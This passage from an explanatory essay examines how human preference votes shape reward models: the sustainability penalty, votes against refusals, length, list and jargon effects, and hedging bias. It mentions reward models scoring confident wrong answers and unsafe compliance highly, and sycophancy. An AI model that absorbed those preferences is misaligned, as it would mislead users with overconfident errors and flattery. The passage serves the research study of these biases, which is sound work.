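Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The table therefore covers few votes that an analyst could easily check against a correct answer.

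### From a feature to the process behind it

A feature that predicts votes may reflect the people who voted, the instructions they received, the screen they used, or how someone chose the prompts and answers. The sustainability result shows how hard it is to tell these apart. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. One person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. It seems less likely that the annotators cared little about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

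The way the project generated its answers probably explains this. Its designers prompted one language model to write four answers with "diverse values", so some answers promoted a value the question did not call for. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers about home insulation. To test the explanation, an analyst could collect votes on prompts where the environment matters and see whether the penalty disappears.

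The annotators' attitudes may still have contributed to the penalty, because it varied with their politics and their country, and irrelevance alone doesn't obviously explain why politics should matter. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight differed between annotators, assuming a normal distribution. For sustainability, the average weight was −0.28 and the standard deviation was 0.22, which implies that about one annotator in ten favoured answers that mentioned it.

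The penalty for refusals on Chatbot Arena looks easier to explain, since many voters had typed the request themselves and wanted it fulfilled. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, by contrast, preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. But the two projects differ in their voters, instructions, prompts and models, so researchers can't tell from this contrast which of these mattered. They would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers, or give one group both sets of instructions.

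Movva and colleagues tested how the votes against refusals affect a reward model. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a safety test where guessing scores 25% rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. This is firm evidence that these votes caused much of the unsafe scoring, but it doesn't show why people cast them. Reversing the labels also assumes that refusing was right in nearly all of those pairs, much as deleting the asthma term assumed that asthma made no difference.

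The design of the screen is the easiest cause of bias to overlook, because it leaves no trace in the text of the answers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses votes from Copilot Arena, which offers programmers two ways to complete their code. Some programmers may accept the first suggestion without reading the second, so the researchers kept only the cases in which someone accepted the second. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to follow annotators' reading and found that they were more likely to reread the answer they chose than the one they rejected. They may have been confirming their choice instead of looking for faults in it, in which case they would miss a persuasive mistake.

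A single weight can also hide opposite preferences. If voters reward agreement when the user is right and punish it equally when the user is wrong, the two effects may cancel, and an analyst will conclude that agreement doesn't matter. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can look for features under conditions they specify, although they still have to know which conditions to choose.

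### Length and confident tone

Long answers often win votes, and researchers commonly call this a bias. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer*, the winning answers were systematically longer, even when the extra length did not make them safer. A hurried voter may take length as a sign of effort.

A longer answer may also contain more of what the person needed. *JudgmentBench* includes 300 comparisons in which annotators returned to judge pairs after the researchers had reversed which answer was longer. It cautions that even if length affects judgments, the effect need not be a bias, because length and quality can be correlated. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of removing the influence of length made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which annotators wanted the longer answer. *compar:IA* (2026),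 which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, says that a taste for long, confident or conversational answers is hard to separate from genuine preference.

To help separate the effects of five features, including length, list formatting and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 answers for each feature, exaggerating it while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of reward models.

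In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs for this feature, so people do seem to prefer lists. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the comparable votes in the training data, but on the rewritten pairs the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. Jargon may have won votes in the original data because it appeared in better answers. Across the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so a reward model can acquire a preference that its voters don't share.

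Where an answer is either right or wrong, a tone can be judged against the truth. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that knows the subject should rank four answers:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

Researchers tested five reward models, and all of them preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The votes in HH-RLHF penalize uncertainty, which would teach a reward model this pattern, although many of the voters may only have been tired of answers that avoided the question.

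Fein and colleagues also compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones, some of them padded from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had treated the preference for length in the votes as an error and curated the training data to remove it, but they overcorrected.

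The researchers' own repair works inside the reward model. They average its internal activations for padded answers and for concise ones, take the difference as a direction p of length 1, and remove that direction from each new activation h:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This reduced the effects of length and hedging without a significant loss of accuracy, but such a simple correction did not work for sycophancy. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits reward models in a related way and chooses which dependencies to reduce for each dataset. Both methods need someone to name the attribute first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by one reward model, discarded the explanations that failed tests on altered answers, and identified six suspected faults, such as higher scores for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw a similar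 distinction in *Position*, where they consider sparse autoencoders better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

For questions without a right answer, the most direct way to test whether a preference for longer answers is a mistake would be to have the same people vote twice. They would vote first at their usual speed, then again after they had time, sources and a reason to check both answers. The preference would be a fault of hurried judgement if it faded on the second vote. If it persisted, it would be part of what people want, and a developer who removed it would be overruling them.
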